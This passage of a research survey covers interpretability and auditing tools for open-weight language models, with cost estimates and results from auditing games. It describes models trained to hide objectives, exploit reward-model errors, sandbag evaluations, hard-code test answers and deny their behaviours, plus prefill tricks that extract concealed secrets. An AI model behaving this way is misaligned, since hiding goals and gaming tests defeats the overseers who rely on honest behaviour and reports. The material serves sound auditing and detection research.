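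In one case study, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The explanations mentioned "Russian" long before the reply began, as though the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language. Someone with only the weights could have formed the same hypothesis from the activations, but could not have checked it against the training data.

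The explanations often contain false details. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean history included a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average, but the results were too noisy to judge a single claim. Longer training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

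These checks cover only claims about the text, which a reader can compare with the original. Claims about what the model intends can't be checked this way, and the verbalizer might infer something that the activation doesn't contain, because it is a full language model. Steering can provide some evidence for these claims. In an explanation of a poem in progress, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They reconstructed vectors from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. Opus 4.6 then switched its planned rhyme about half the time. With R1, an auditor could change "Tibet" to "Norway" in the explanation and see whether the code improves.

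### Reading neurons directly

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that an auditor may not need a dictionary to find which parts of a model produce a given behaviour. People usually build a dictionary, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because neurons are polysemantic. But an SAE leaves a reconstruction error, can split or absorb features, and may have to be trained again for each new version of the model. Using the neurons directly avoids the extra training and the reconstruction error.

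The argument depends on which of an MLP's vectors is examined. An MLP computes a long list of neuron values, then compresses it into the shorter vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons with SAEs used the compressed vector. Each neuron value passes through its own nonlinear function, which is a reason to expect individual values to be meaningful. Using the neuron values instead cut the number of units needed to account for a behaviour by a factor of about 100.

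The method starts from a pair of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent", and a target, the score of "are" minus the score of "is". For each neuron:

attribution = (value on the first prompt − value on the second) × effect of a small change on the target

One backward pass estimates the effects of all neurons. It treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers, which makes the estimates less noisy. Arora and colleagues then kept the neurons with the largest attributions and set all the others to their average values. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and switching them off removed nearly all of it. SAEs from Llama Scope did about as well.

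Choosing between "is" and "are" is a simple task, though, and the 200 neurons still need labels. Since neurons can be polysemantic, switching one off could change other behaviour too. Arora and colleagues also traced how a model answers a question that requires finding a city's state and then the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step and changed the answer by steering those neurons. To use the method on R1, an auditor would have to add hooks inside the MLPs and find enough memory for a backward pass.

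### Choosing a tool

If an auditor suspects a specific behaviour, such as careless code after a mention of Tibet, and can collect a few hundred labelled examples, a probe remains the best first choice. Oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on narrow tasks consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. An oracle is more useful when the auditor has no examples yet, because the auditor can ask it a new question without training anything, or when the question is open, such as why R1 dropped a plan. If the suspicion is about one token, such as the one where a program leaves out a security check, neuron attributions can show what pushed the model towards it.

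An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for needs tools that work without a specific question. An SAE can scan millions of tokens, while a natural language autoencoder produces readable text but is practical only for short passages. The two work well together because the auditor can use the SAE to find tokens where the problem replies differ from normal ones, then read the natural language autoencoder's explanations of those tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the explanations to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. If the model has no published SAE, a Jacobian lens is quicker to make than a new SAE. *RepBench* (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses for Gemma 4 models, which Google's Gemma Scope suites do not cover.

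An auditor with a small budget can use the logit lens, which needs almost no compute beyond running the model, or the published Jacobian lenses and autoencoders, which need little more. The published lenses and autoencoders are all for models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, so none was made for R1. One cheap substitute for R1 is the 70B model that DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.3 70B on R1's answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their autoencoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully, so the published one for Llama 3.3 70B may work on DeepSeek's 70B model. The auditor should first run CrowdStrike's prompts on that model to check whether mentioning Tibet makes its code worse. If it doesn't, the model's activations can't explain why R1's code gets worse.

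## The total cost in compute, storage and skilled people

Renting the hardware to record activations, train one SAE and label its latents costs about $100 for an 8-billion-parameter model and a little over $4,000 for a trillion-parameter model. Running the model for later experiments costs more than that, and wages probably cost even more.

### GPU rental prices

The rental price of an H100 chip varies widely between sellers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts actual rentals at $2.74 an hour in mid-October and the median advertised rate at $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists hourly prices from $1.49 on the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. Amazon charges $47.76 an hour for a machine with eight H100s, or $5.97 per chip.

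The H200 has more memory, which matters for the largest models. Hyperbolic, a company that rents them out, lists July prices from $3.49 to about $6.90 per chip per hour in *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* CoreWeave's smallest unit was a machine with eight H200s at $50.44 an hour. The newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $5.45 for the newest chips, but that group also includes a consumer graphics card.

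Any budget will go out of date quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reported that H200 rents had risen 160% since January and H100 rents 35%. A Russian report citing the same firm, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gave 143% and 54% respectively. S&P Global Energy has started publishing daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips, which should make estimates easier to update.

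A team with enough money may still be unable to rent a machine. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that almost none were available early that year. Renting one eight-GPU machine for longer costs no more than renting ten at once and is probably easier to arrange.

### Three budgets

The table uses $3.50 an hour for an H100 and $50 an hour for a machine with eight H200s. It uses $23 per terabyte a month for cloud storage and, for labelling, $0.15 per million tokens, which was OpenAI's launch price for GPT-4o-mini input. The last two are older list prices and may have changed. A dagger marks published quantities, and the other figures are calculated.

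| Part | One SAE, 8B model (32k latents) | One SAE, trillion-parameter model (131k latents) | One SAE for each of 32 layers, 8B model (32k latents each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 40M tokens†, 1 GPU-hour, $4 | 3B tokens†, 480 GPU-hours, $3,000 | 40M tokens, 1 GPU-hour, $4 |
| Storage for a month | 305 GiB†, $8 | 33 TB†, $760 | 9.5 TiB, $240 |
| SAE training | 1–8 GPU-hours, $4–$30 | 20–125 GPU-hours, $70–$440 | 40–240 GPU-hours, $130–$850 |
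| Labelling | 0.5B tokens, $75 | 2B tokens, $300 | 16B tokens, $2,400 |
| Serving the model for 160 hours | $560 | $8,000 | $560 |
| Total | about $650–$680 | about $12,100–$12,500 | about $3,300–$4,100 |

**Forward passes.** A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 16 billion for an 8B model. An H100 can do almost 1,000 trillion operations a second at best. At a sixth of that speed, it would process about 10,000 tokens a second, and 40 million tokens would take just over an hour. The trillion-parameter column uses the speed that Goodfire reported for Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire doesn't name its GPUs, so the H200 price is an assumption.

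**SAE training.** Using each number in an SAE's two matrices takes a multiplication and an addition, and training does this about three times, once forwards and twice backwards:

operations per activation ≈ 12 × latents × length of the activation vector

The formula agrees with the one precise timing that Lieberum and colleagues give for Gemma Scope. For an SAE with 131,000 latents, they processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, reaching 50.8% of the chips' peak speed. The formula gives 23 trillion operations for that batch, and at that speed the chips could do about 22 trillion in 45 milliseconds.

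Few outsiders will reach half of peak speed. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours per SAE on an A100, or about 8% of peak, though that time may include running Gemma. The lower end of each range in the table assumes Google's efficiency, and the upper end assumes Korznikov's.

One GPU is enough to train SAEs on a model with about 8 billion parameters. *DLM-Scope* (2026) used a single H100 to train SAEs on Llama 3 8B, with 150 million tokens for each. Someone with a smaller budget could record activations for fewer tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a 64k-latent SAE for Qwen3-8B preserved 98.4% of the model's prediction quality when trained on 5 million tokens and 98.9% when trained on 500 million. Its label scores were 0.852 and 0.866 respectively. But according to the paper's subtitle, such scores do not guarantee that the same features reappear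 in another run. An SAE trained on few tokens may be good enough to practise on but still be poor evidence about any one latent.

The Kimi column assumes 131,000 latents, because Goodfire doesn't give the width of its SAE. A dictionary of 2.4 million latents, the most that Goodfire's recording could support, would have 34 billion parameters and need several GPUs just to hold it. Training would take 18 times as long and cost roughly $1,200 to $8,000, and labelling would cost another $5,400.

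**Labelling.** The typical method uses 15 text sequences to write a label and 100 to test it. If each has 128 tokens, labelling takes about 15,000 tokens per latent, most of them for the test. Skipping the test would cut the labelling bill for the 8B model from $75 to about $10, but labels are wrong often enough that the test is worth paying for. With a labelling model that costs twenty times as much, the bill including the test would be $1,500.

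**Serving.** A graphics card costs the same whether it is running the model or sitting idle while the auditor reads results. The table assumes the model stays loaded for one working month. An auditor can reduce this cost by preparing experiments in advance and running them together, or by using a shared service such as NDIF if it hosts the model.

These totals hold only if everything works the first time. Training SAEs at four values of L0, another from a second random start and the three baselines that Korznikov and colleagues recommend would give an outsider eight SAEs instead of one. The seven extra SAEs would add at most about $200 for the 8B model and $3,100 for the large one, since the recording happens only once.

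### Covering every layer

A forward pass computes the residual stream after every layer, so recording 32 layers takes no more passes than recording one. However, someone who wants only layer 15 can stop each pass there and save about half the compute. Storage, SAE training and labelling all grow with the number of layers. In the third column, labelling costs more than everything else combined.

Kimi K2 has 61 layers. Saving the activations from all of them for 3 billion tokens would take about 2 petabytes and cost roughly $46,000 a month, compared with $3,000 for the forward passes. Each machine would also have to write more than 9 gigabytes a second to disk.

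Replaying a smaller set of activations during training would make this far cheaper. According to Koriagin and colleagues' results, an SAE with about 131,000 latents needs 160 million distinct activations. Storing that many for each of Kimi's 61 layers would take 107 terabytes and cost about $2,500 a month, and the forward passes to collect them would cost under $200. Training 61 SAEs would cost between $1,700 and $11,400, and labelling them would cost about $18,000. A small organisation could afford that, but nobody has shown that the replay results hold for a model a hundred times larger than the ones tested.

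Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them. This may not hold for an outsider who pays retail prices for storage. In the first column, storing activations for a month costs twice as much as recording them again.

### What developers' own suites took

Gemma Scope is the best-documented large suite. It covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total, and the full suite has over 2,000 SAEs counting versions with different sparsity. Google trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, saved about 20 pebibytes of activations and used over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

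Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. A fifth of that is about 35,000 hours on an H100 at half of peak speed, or roughly $120,000 at present prices. Storing 20 pebibytes in the cloud would cost about $500,000 a month at list price, so an outsider who copied the method would spend more on storage than on GPUs. Running the Gemma models on the text accounts for 1% or 2% of the operations, and nearly all the rest went into training SAEs.

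Lieberum and colleagues used 100 tebibytes to store activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in Gemma 2 9B, at 32 bits per number. Storing them at 16 bits would have halved that, and *Llama Scope* reports that 16 bits work about as well. Training one SAE at full speed also required reading more than a gibibyte of data per second, so Google's engineers set up servers that read each stretch of data once and passed it to several training jobs.

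*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind put the storage at about 110 petabytes when it announced the suite. The most resource-intensive tools were cross-layer transcoders, which learn to predict the outputs of MLPs in many layers from the activations that enter them. Each layer's latents need a separate decoder for their own layer and every later one, so a 26-layer model needs 351 decoders instead of 26. McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation by skipping inactive latents and saved training time by starting from already trained single-layer dictionaries. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

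They also saved money on the chat models by training the base models' SAEs a little further on the chat models' own answers to public prompts, instead of training new SAEs. An outsider can do the same wherever a suite of SAEs exists for the base model.

OpenMOSS's Llama Scope is nearer to what a university group can attempt. Its 256 SAEs cover four places in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and have 32,000 or 128,000 latents each. By the formula above, training them all on a billion tokens would take about 580 H100-hours at Google's efficiency and cost about $2,000. At the efficiency of Korznikov and colleagues, it would cost closer to $13,000. That is a small fraction of Gemma Scope's cost, mainly because OpenMOSS trained far fewer SAEs and used a single sparsity of 50 active latents.

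Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* has 544 SAEs, by a count of its models, layers and sparsity settings, which is more than Llama Scope has. But they cover only the residual stream. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* also covers attention and MLP outputs in its SAEs for Qwen3's chat models, and these two extra places in each layer triple the storage and training.

### Skills and staff

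Author lists give a rough idea of how many people a project needed, but not how many hours they worked. Gemma Scope has ten authors and Llama Scope has twelve. Gemma Scope 2 has six, and McDougall did most of the work, though he adapted training code that colleagues had written for the first suite. Goodfire's February 2026 post on Kimi K2 Thinking has three authors. Neuronpedia credits David Chanin alone with SAEs for models in four families.

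If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends three months, or about 500 hours, on a trillion-parameter model, the labor costs $50,000, four times the hardware bill in the table.

The skills needed differ between the steps:

- Running a model across many GPUs and recording from it correctly is the rarest engineering skill on the list. Tools such as vLLM-Lens now handle much of it for the residual stream.
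- Training an SAE on a small model has become routine. For *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers trained SAEs on two small Qwen3 models with the default settings of a public library, sparsify, and tuned nothing for either model except the choice of layers. Noticing a bad result still takes experience. OpenMOSS's rules of thumb are that about 10% of latents should never fire in 100,000 tokens and that fewer than 2% should fire on more than a tenth of them.
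- Designing data sets takes the most judgement. The wording of the examples affected Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes far more than the choice of layer did.
- Running an audit takes a knowledge of statistics and some patience, because the auditor must decide which controls to run, how many programs to generate and when a difference is too small to mean anything.

Coding agents (language models that write and run programs on their own) probably help most with the first two, where software can check the result. An agent that modifies an inference server can compare its vectors with those from plain Transformers, and an agent that trains an SAE can count dead latents and start again. There is no such check for whether a data set is misleading. An agent that judged Apollo's deception probe by its first good scores would have stopped, as many people would, before running the controls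 that von Klinski and colleagues added.

### Relying on tools that others built

The cheapest option is to use an SAE that somebody else has already trained. Neuronpedia lets people search 50 million latents and other directions, either by the meaning of their labels or by running a text through the model. An outsider who studies Llama 3.1 8B can skip the storage, training and labelling in the third column, which cost about $2,800 to $3,500.

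Llama Scope's SAEs also work reasonably well outside the conditions of their training. OpenMOSS tested them on 4,000 chat conversations with the instruction-tuned version of Llama. Replacing layer 15's activations with one SAE's reconstruction raised the prediction error by 0.090, compared with 0.162 in the base model. On documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times as long as the training texts, the reconstruction error rose by 12%. These are averages, so we can't tell from them whether the SAEs have latents for habits the model learned only in chat training, which an auditor would usually want to find.

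A hosted service can close. In December 2024 Goodfire opened an interface and API for Llama 3.3 70B that let users browse its latents, set them by hand, or have a program choose latents for a behaviour they described. In February 2026 it announced that it had "deprecated" both, so anyone who had built an audit on them had to move it. The SAE is still available, but using it independently requires running the 70B model, which at 16 bits fits on two H200s for roughly $7 to $13 an hour. Neuronpedia depends on grants and donors, including Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. It offers its data for export, so an auditor should save the SAE weights, labels and activating examples at the start of a project.

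Ready-made tools are scarcest for the largest models. The biggest models on Neuronpedia's list are Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the list has no SAEs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It has nothing for Moonshot's Kimi K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro or DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also omits Goodfire's SAEs for DeepSeek-R1, so a few tools for these models may exist elsewhere. Goodfire's post on Kimi K2 Thinking describes an SAE but doesn't provide a download. An outsider working on these models should expect to need everything in the second column.

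## Tests on models with planted behaviours

An outsider who has paid for an SAE and its labels can't check whether they explain why mentions of Tibet make DeepSeek-R1 write worse code, because nobody outside DeepSeek knows the real cause. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a behaviour in a model. They typically fine-tune an open-weight model on conversations that show the behaviour or on invented documents that describe it, and then train it to deny the behaviour when asked. Auditors who don't know what was planted then investigate the model with different sets of tools.

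The useful result is how much a tool improves the auditors' success rate. If auditors find a behaviour in 35% of attempts by chatting with the model and in 37% when they also have an SAE, the SAE has contributed little, even if its latents look relevant afterwards. A complete test also includes models with nothing planted in them, to measure how often auditors report a planted behaviour that isn't there.

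Most of these tests compare black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, with white-box tools, which read or change its activations. Holding the weights helps with both. For example, an auditor can write the start of a reply and let the model continue it, or make the model write the user's side of the conversation, which an ordinary chat window does not allow.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

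Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, ran the audit that most later audits copy. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a chat model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The model exploited these errors as a goal, whereas OpenAI's goblins came from one such error by accident. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

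So people can uncover an objective that a model conceals, but four teams are too few to show which tools led to their success. The audit also didn't measure how often teams would make false accusations, because it included no models without a hidden objective, as Taylor and Bloom point out in their commentary on a later audit. And the same people can't repeat the exercise, since they now know the answer.

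Researchers have since rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data and copies from three stages of training (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Anthropic says the first stage of training used invented documents describing 52 reward-model errors, and that attempts to expose the finished model by prompting alone failed. Anyone can check a theory about the model against the data and checkpoints, which R1's users cannot do because they have neither.

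One forum post, *When Are Concealment Features Learned*, builds on an SAE analysis of 3,573 pairs of the rebuilt model's replies, with one reply in each pair concealing the objective and the other confessing it. After correcting for multiple comparisons, 43 latents were consistently more active during concealment, and at least one of them was inactive in the original Llama. This is one person's informal analysis, and it began with replies already sorted into concealing and confessing. An auditor who had such replies could train a probe on them instead.

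In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced human auditors with AI agents to make audits repeatable. One agent found seven of ten planted behaviours just by holding hundreds of parallel conversations with each model.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of tools. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B and made four versions of each, 56 models in total. The versions combine two ways of planting the behaviour (conversations or documents) with a milder and a stricter way of training the model not to confess. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in ordinary replies. Others are narrower, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

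The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model and set its system prompt, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a real auditor with one right guess and nine wrong ones would still have to find out which was right. AuditBench also has no models without planted behaviours, so it doesn't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one.

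| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun, with a helper model | black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
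| Summaries of test conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools succeeded because of a helper model. One tool has the model under study continue plain text. Because the text has none of the markers that normally set up a chat, the model may write things it would not say as an assistant. In two thirds of the runs without the helper, the investigator never tried this tool. In the assisted version, the helper wrote 20 or 100 varied openings and gave the investigator all the continuations.

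Nearly all of the gain came from the models trained on documents. On these, assisted text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stricter training. The four versions are equal in number, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own flaw writes similar documents when it continues plain text. DeepSeek presumably did not train R1 on reports that R1 writes bad code for Tibet, so an auditor of R1 is unlikely to see rates above 80%.

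#### What the SAE added

The SAE tool used parts that anyone can download. Sheshadri and colleagues took Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, along with its labels, and ran 50 fixed prompts through each target model. They kept the 50 strongest latents at each token. Claude Haiku then discarded latents whose labels concerned grammar or other low-level patterns, and scored how well the remaining latents at each token fit a common theme. The tool dropped tokens that scored below 0.4 and gave the investigator the rest.

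Neither SAEs nor the logit lens gave much benefit on any of the four kinds of model. Two features of the design may have limited the SAE. Goodfire trained it on the original Llama, so it could not have learned a direction that the planting created. The investigator also couldn't request latents for its own prompts, and a model that changes only when someone discusses foreign policy may show nothing unusual on 50 general questions about its goals.

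Other white-box tools did a little better on the easiest targets. On the document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the average across all five white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the conversation-trained models with the same training, success rose only from 33.5% to 34.4%. After the stricter training, white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in words, were among the strongest tools and beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

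The strongest evidence for SAEs comes from a model that is sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone raises specific legislation. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The latents concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 65 comparisons, so one such gap among 56 models would not be surprising. Chance is a less likely explanation here, though, because the record shows that the investigator followed the latents to the right subject. However, this model was one of the 12 on which the researchers tuned their tools, including the 0.4 threshold. Activation oracles found the same behaviour in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the assisted black-box tools found it in 15.

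The SAE also produced relevant latents for a model trained to cheat at programming. When a problem can't be solved, this model hard-codes the tests' expected answers and presents the code as a complete solution. One latent was labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

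#### From evidence to a finding

Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool can bring up evidence that points to the planted behaviour without making the investigator any more likely to name it. They measured the evidence and the investigator's success separately. In one test, a language model that already knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of a tool's output was strong evidence for it. The investigator had the harder job of working out the behaviour without being told.

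The programming case shows why the second job is harder. The label is a subject, competitive programming, but the fault is in what the model does when a problem has no solution. To find the fault, the investigator had to think of giving the model an impossible problem and reading its code. Similarly, an auditor of R1 with a list of latents for Tibet and industrial control systems would learn nothing about security unless they thought of testing the model's programs for vulnerabilities, as CrowdStrike did.

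Investigators can also misread evidence. One planted model becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigators took it for sycophancy. In other runs, the extra tool distracted the investigator from approaches that would have worked. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Steering towards honesty made models falsely confess to faults, and the investigators followed up these confessions.

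A more capable investigator might do better with the same latents, so Sheshadri and colleagues' result partly reflects the abilities of Claude Haiku 4.5. They expect that tool design may matter less as agents improve. A person who knows how SAEs fail might have set the impossible problem, or might have been misled in some other way.

The researchers also found a fault they had not planted. Some of their models finished a reply and then wrote the user's next message. A language model that reviewed 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts noticed the habit, and a more specific check found it in about a fifth of the transcripts sampled. The cause was in the training data for the stricter method, where on average 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst one fell from 66.3%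 of replies to 0.6% on a small test set. They then repeated all their experiments on the corrected models. An outsider could have noticed the habit but not found its cause, as with OpenAI's goblins.

### The sandbagging game

In AuditBench, talking to the model worked better than examining its internals. The reverse was true in the sandbagging game, though the auditors didn't realise it until afterwards. Taylor and colleagues split into two teams. One prepared five models, and the other, of three or four people, had to decide which models underperformed on purpose and on which tests.

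The auditors had the weights, the tokenizer and transcripts of the tests. They also had Llama 3.1 8B, which they knew to be innocent. The rules barred them from working out which published model each suspect came from, because they could then have compared the suspect with its original. They had 160 person-hours for a first phase, in which they could not train the models, and 80 for a second, in which they could. This is how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

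| Model | What it really was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | underperformed on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | underperformed only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | innocent, with odd habits of speech | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | innocent, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | innocent | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors were right about one model out of five. Their report called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". Yew was Llama 3.1 8B, which the auditors used as their innocent reference, with added layers that did nothing. They had expected a model of its apparent size to be more capable, and they read its ordinary mistakes as deliberate. Their stated probabilities of guilt probably overstate their confidence, because to win they had to assign at least 90% to every guilty model and no more than 50% to every innocent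 one.

The auditors based these judgements mainly on reading transcripts and on checking whether different system prompts sharply raised a model's scores. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned to imitate the answers of a real weaker model. The prompts raised the scores of innocent models about as much as those of guilty ones. The auditors had caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no innocent model in a practice game of 40 person-hours. That game was easier because the guilty models made more obvious mistakes and the innocent ones had no odd habits.

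#### The probes they did not trust

The auditors also trained deception probes like Apollo Research's, which are built from honest and dishonest instructions. Cedar scored high on test after test relative to both ordinary chat and the reference model, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. These results pointed to the right answer, but the auditors still put Cedar at 25%.

The auditors had confirmed that their probes worked on statements left out of training, and that scores rose when they told a model to underperform, but they were not sure what the probes were detecting. The team that trained Baobab and Oak had made both models overuse double negatives, after seeing such phrases set off deception probes before. The auditors could see the probes responding to these phrases but had no way to remove the effect. Maple also scored high, because the auditors had calibrated the probes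 on a small set of conversations. This effect went away when Taylor and colleagues later used the much more varied Alpaca set. Oak's final-layer probe gave results that made no sense, and the auditors rightly discarded it when its scores did not rise with prompted underperformance.

The probes gave misleading or unusable scores on three models and a correct warning on one, Cedar. Even Cedar's scores were puzzling on tic-tac-toe, where the probes tended to indicate more deception when it played well than when it blundered. In hindsight, the auditors should have trusted the probe on Cedar and ignored the others, but that was harder to tell during the audit. Taylor and colleagues think that spending more time on which words set off the probes would have justified somewhat more confidence, though not certainty.

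In the second phase, the auditors changed their verdict on Cedar after fine-tuning it on a single correct answer from a test, which sharply improved its score on that test. They ran out of time to try this on Yew or on the hacking exercises. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by 35 percentage points. The method needs only the weights and one good answer, so an outsider can use it. It can also raise false alarms. Baobab, which was innocent, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the auditors continued to accuse it.

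#### The SAE analysis afterwards

The auditors did not use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Once everyone knew the answers, Taylor and colleagues tried Goodfire's SAE on Cedar and Oak, both fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the most active latents on the tests had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal. In the original Llama, more of the top latents concerned the tasks themselves, such as step-by-step mathematical reasoning.

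One latent was labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". In Cedar it was more active on the tests than in ordinary chat, and this difference was larger than in the original Llama or in Cedar with its password. This is only weak evidence that Cedar internally represented its answers as wrong. Part of the difference arose because the latent was less active than normal in Cedar's ordinary chat, and its activity only weakly tracked how much Cedar underperformed on each test. The latent was also not among the most active ones, so an auditor would have needed some reason to look for it.

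Latent labels can also mislead. On the tests, the original Llama's most active latent had a label about refusing an unethical request, although the model refused nothing. An auditor who saw this in a suspect model could easily have taken it as evidence of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues remained "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped. Taylor and Bloom add that the exploration was fairly quick and perhaps left too much room for personal interpretation, and that a longer one might have favoured SAEs.

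The dispute is hard to settle because the most informative comparisons used models that the auditors did not have. Without a comparison to Llama, a latent that is active in Cedar might be just as active in any model being tested. Someone studying R1 has a similar problem. They may be able to compare a chat model with its base version, but they can't get a copy of R1 that differs only in writing good code when the prompt mentions Tibet.

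The tests involved one team of auditors and ten models, counting the practice game, which is too few to measure a success rate for any of these methods. The planted behaviour may also have been unusual. Taylor and Bloom suspect that Cedar and Oak did not represent themselves as sandbagging, because they were trained to imitate a weaker model without being given a reason to do so. A model that underperforms deliberately might plan it in its reasoning text, where auditors could read it, or might resist the training that exposed Cedar.

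Concealment affects how easily a planted behaviour is found, though. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two innocent models.

### Getting a model to reveal a secret

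Researchers who have the original model can use it as a control to show whether a white-box tool is detecting the planted behaviour or something that was already there. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) included this control in a comparison of tools in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of model that use a piece of knowledge and deny having it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The third answers questions as though it knows whether the user is a man or a woman.

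They then gave a much smaller language model the output of one tool and asked it to guess the secret. For the SAEs, they had to choose which latents to show, and they ranked them with this formula:

score = (average activation on the chosen tokens) × log(1 / share of all tokens where the latent is active)

The second part gives rare latents more weight. Using natural logarithms, a latent active on one token in ten gets a weight of 2.3, and one active on one token in 10,000 gets 9.2, so the more common latent has to be four times as active to rank equally.

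On ordinary requests, the logit lens and the SAEs both raised the auditor's success in most settings. The same information from the original model didn't help, and sometimes misled the auditor, except with the Base64 model, because the original could already decode a little Base64. This is good evidence that the tools detected something training had added. Lists of words worked better than descriptions of SAE latents, which were broader and depended on the quality of the labels.

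The black-box methods still did best when the auditor asked for the secret directly. For the Base64 and gender models, the auditor got the right answer more than 90% of the time, either by starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and letting it continue or by having the model write the user's messages. White-box tools helped less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret is absent from the activations on many replies. For R1, this suggests recording activations while it writes the program rather than while it answers questions about Tibet.

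Hardly anything worked on direct questions with the secret-word model. An earlier draft of the study had reported that white-box tools did very well on it, but the researchers had trained that version of the model only on a few hundred conversations about the secret word, which biased its activations towards the word all the time. The white-box tools lost their advantage after the researchers added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

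### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

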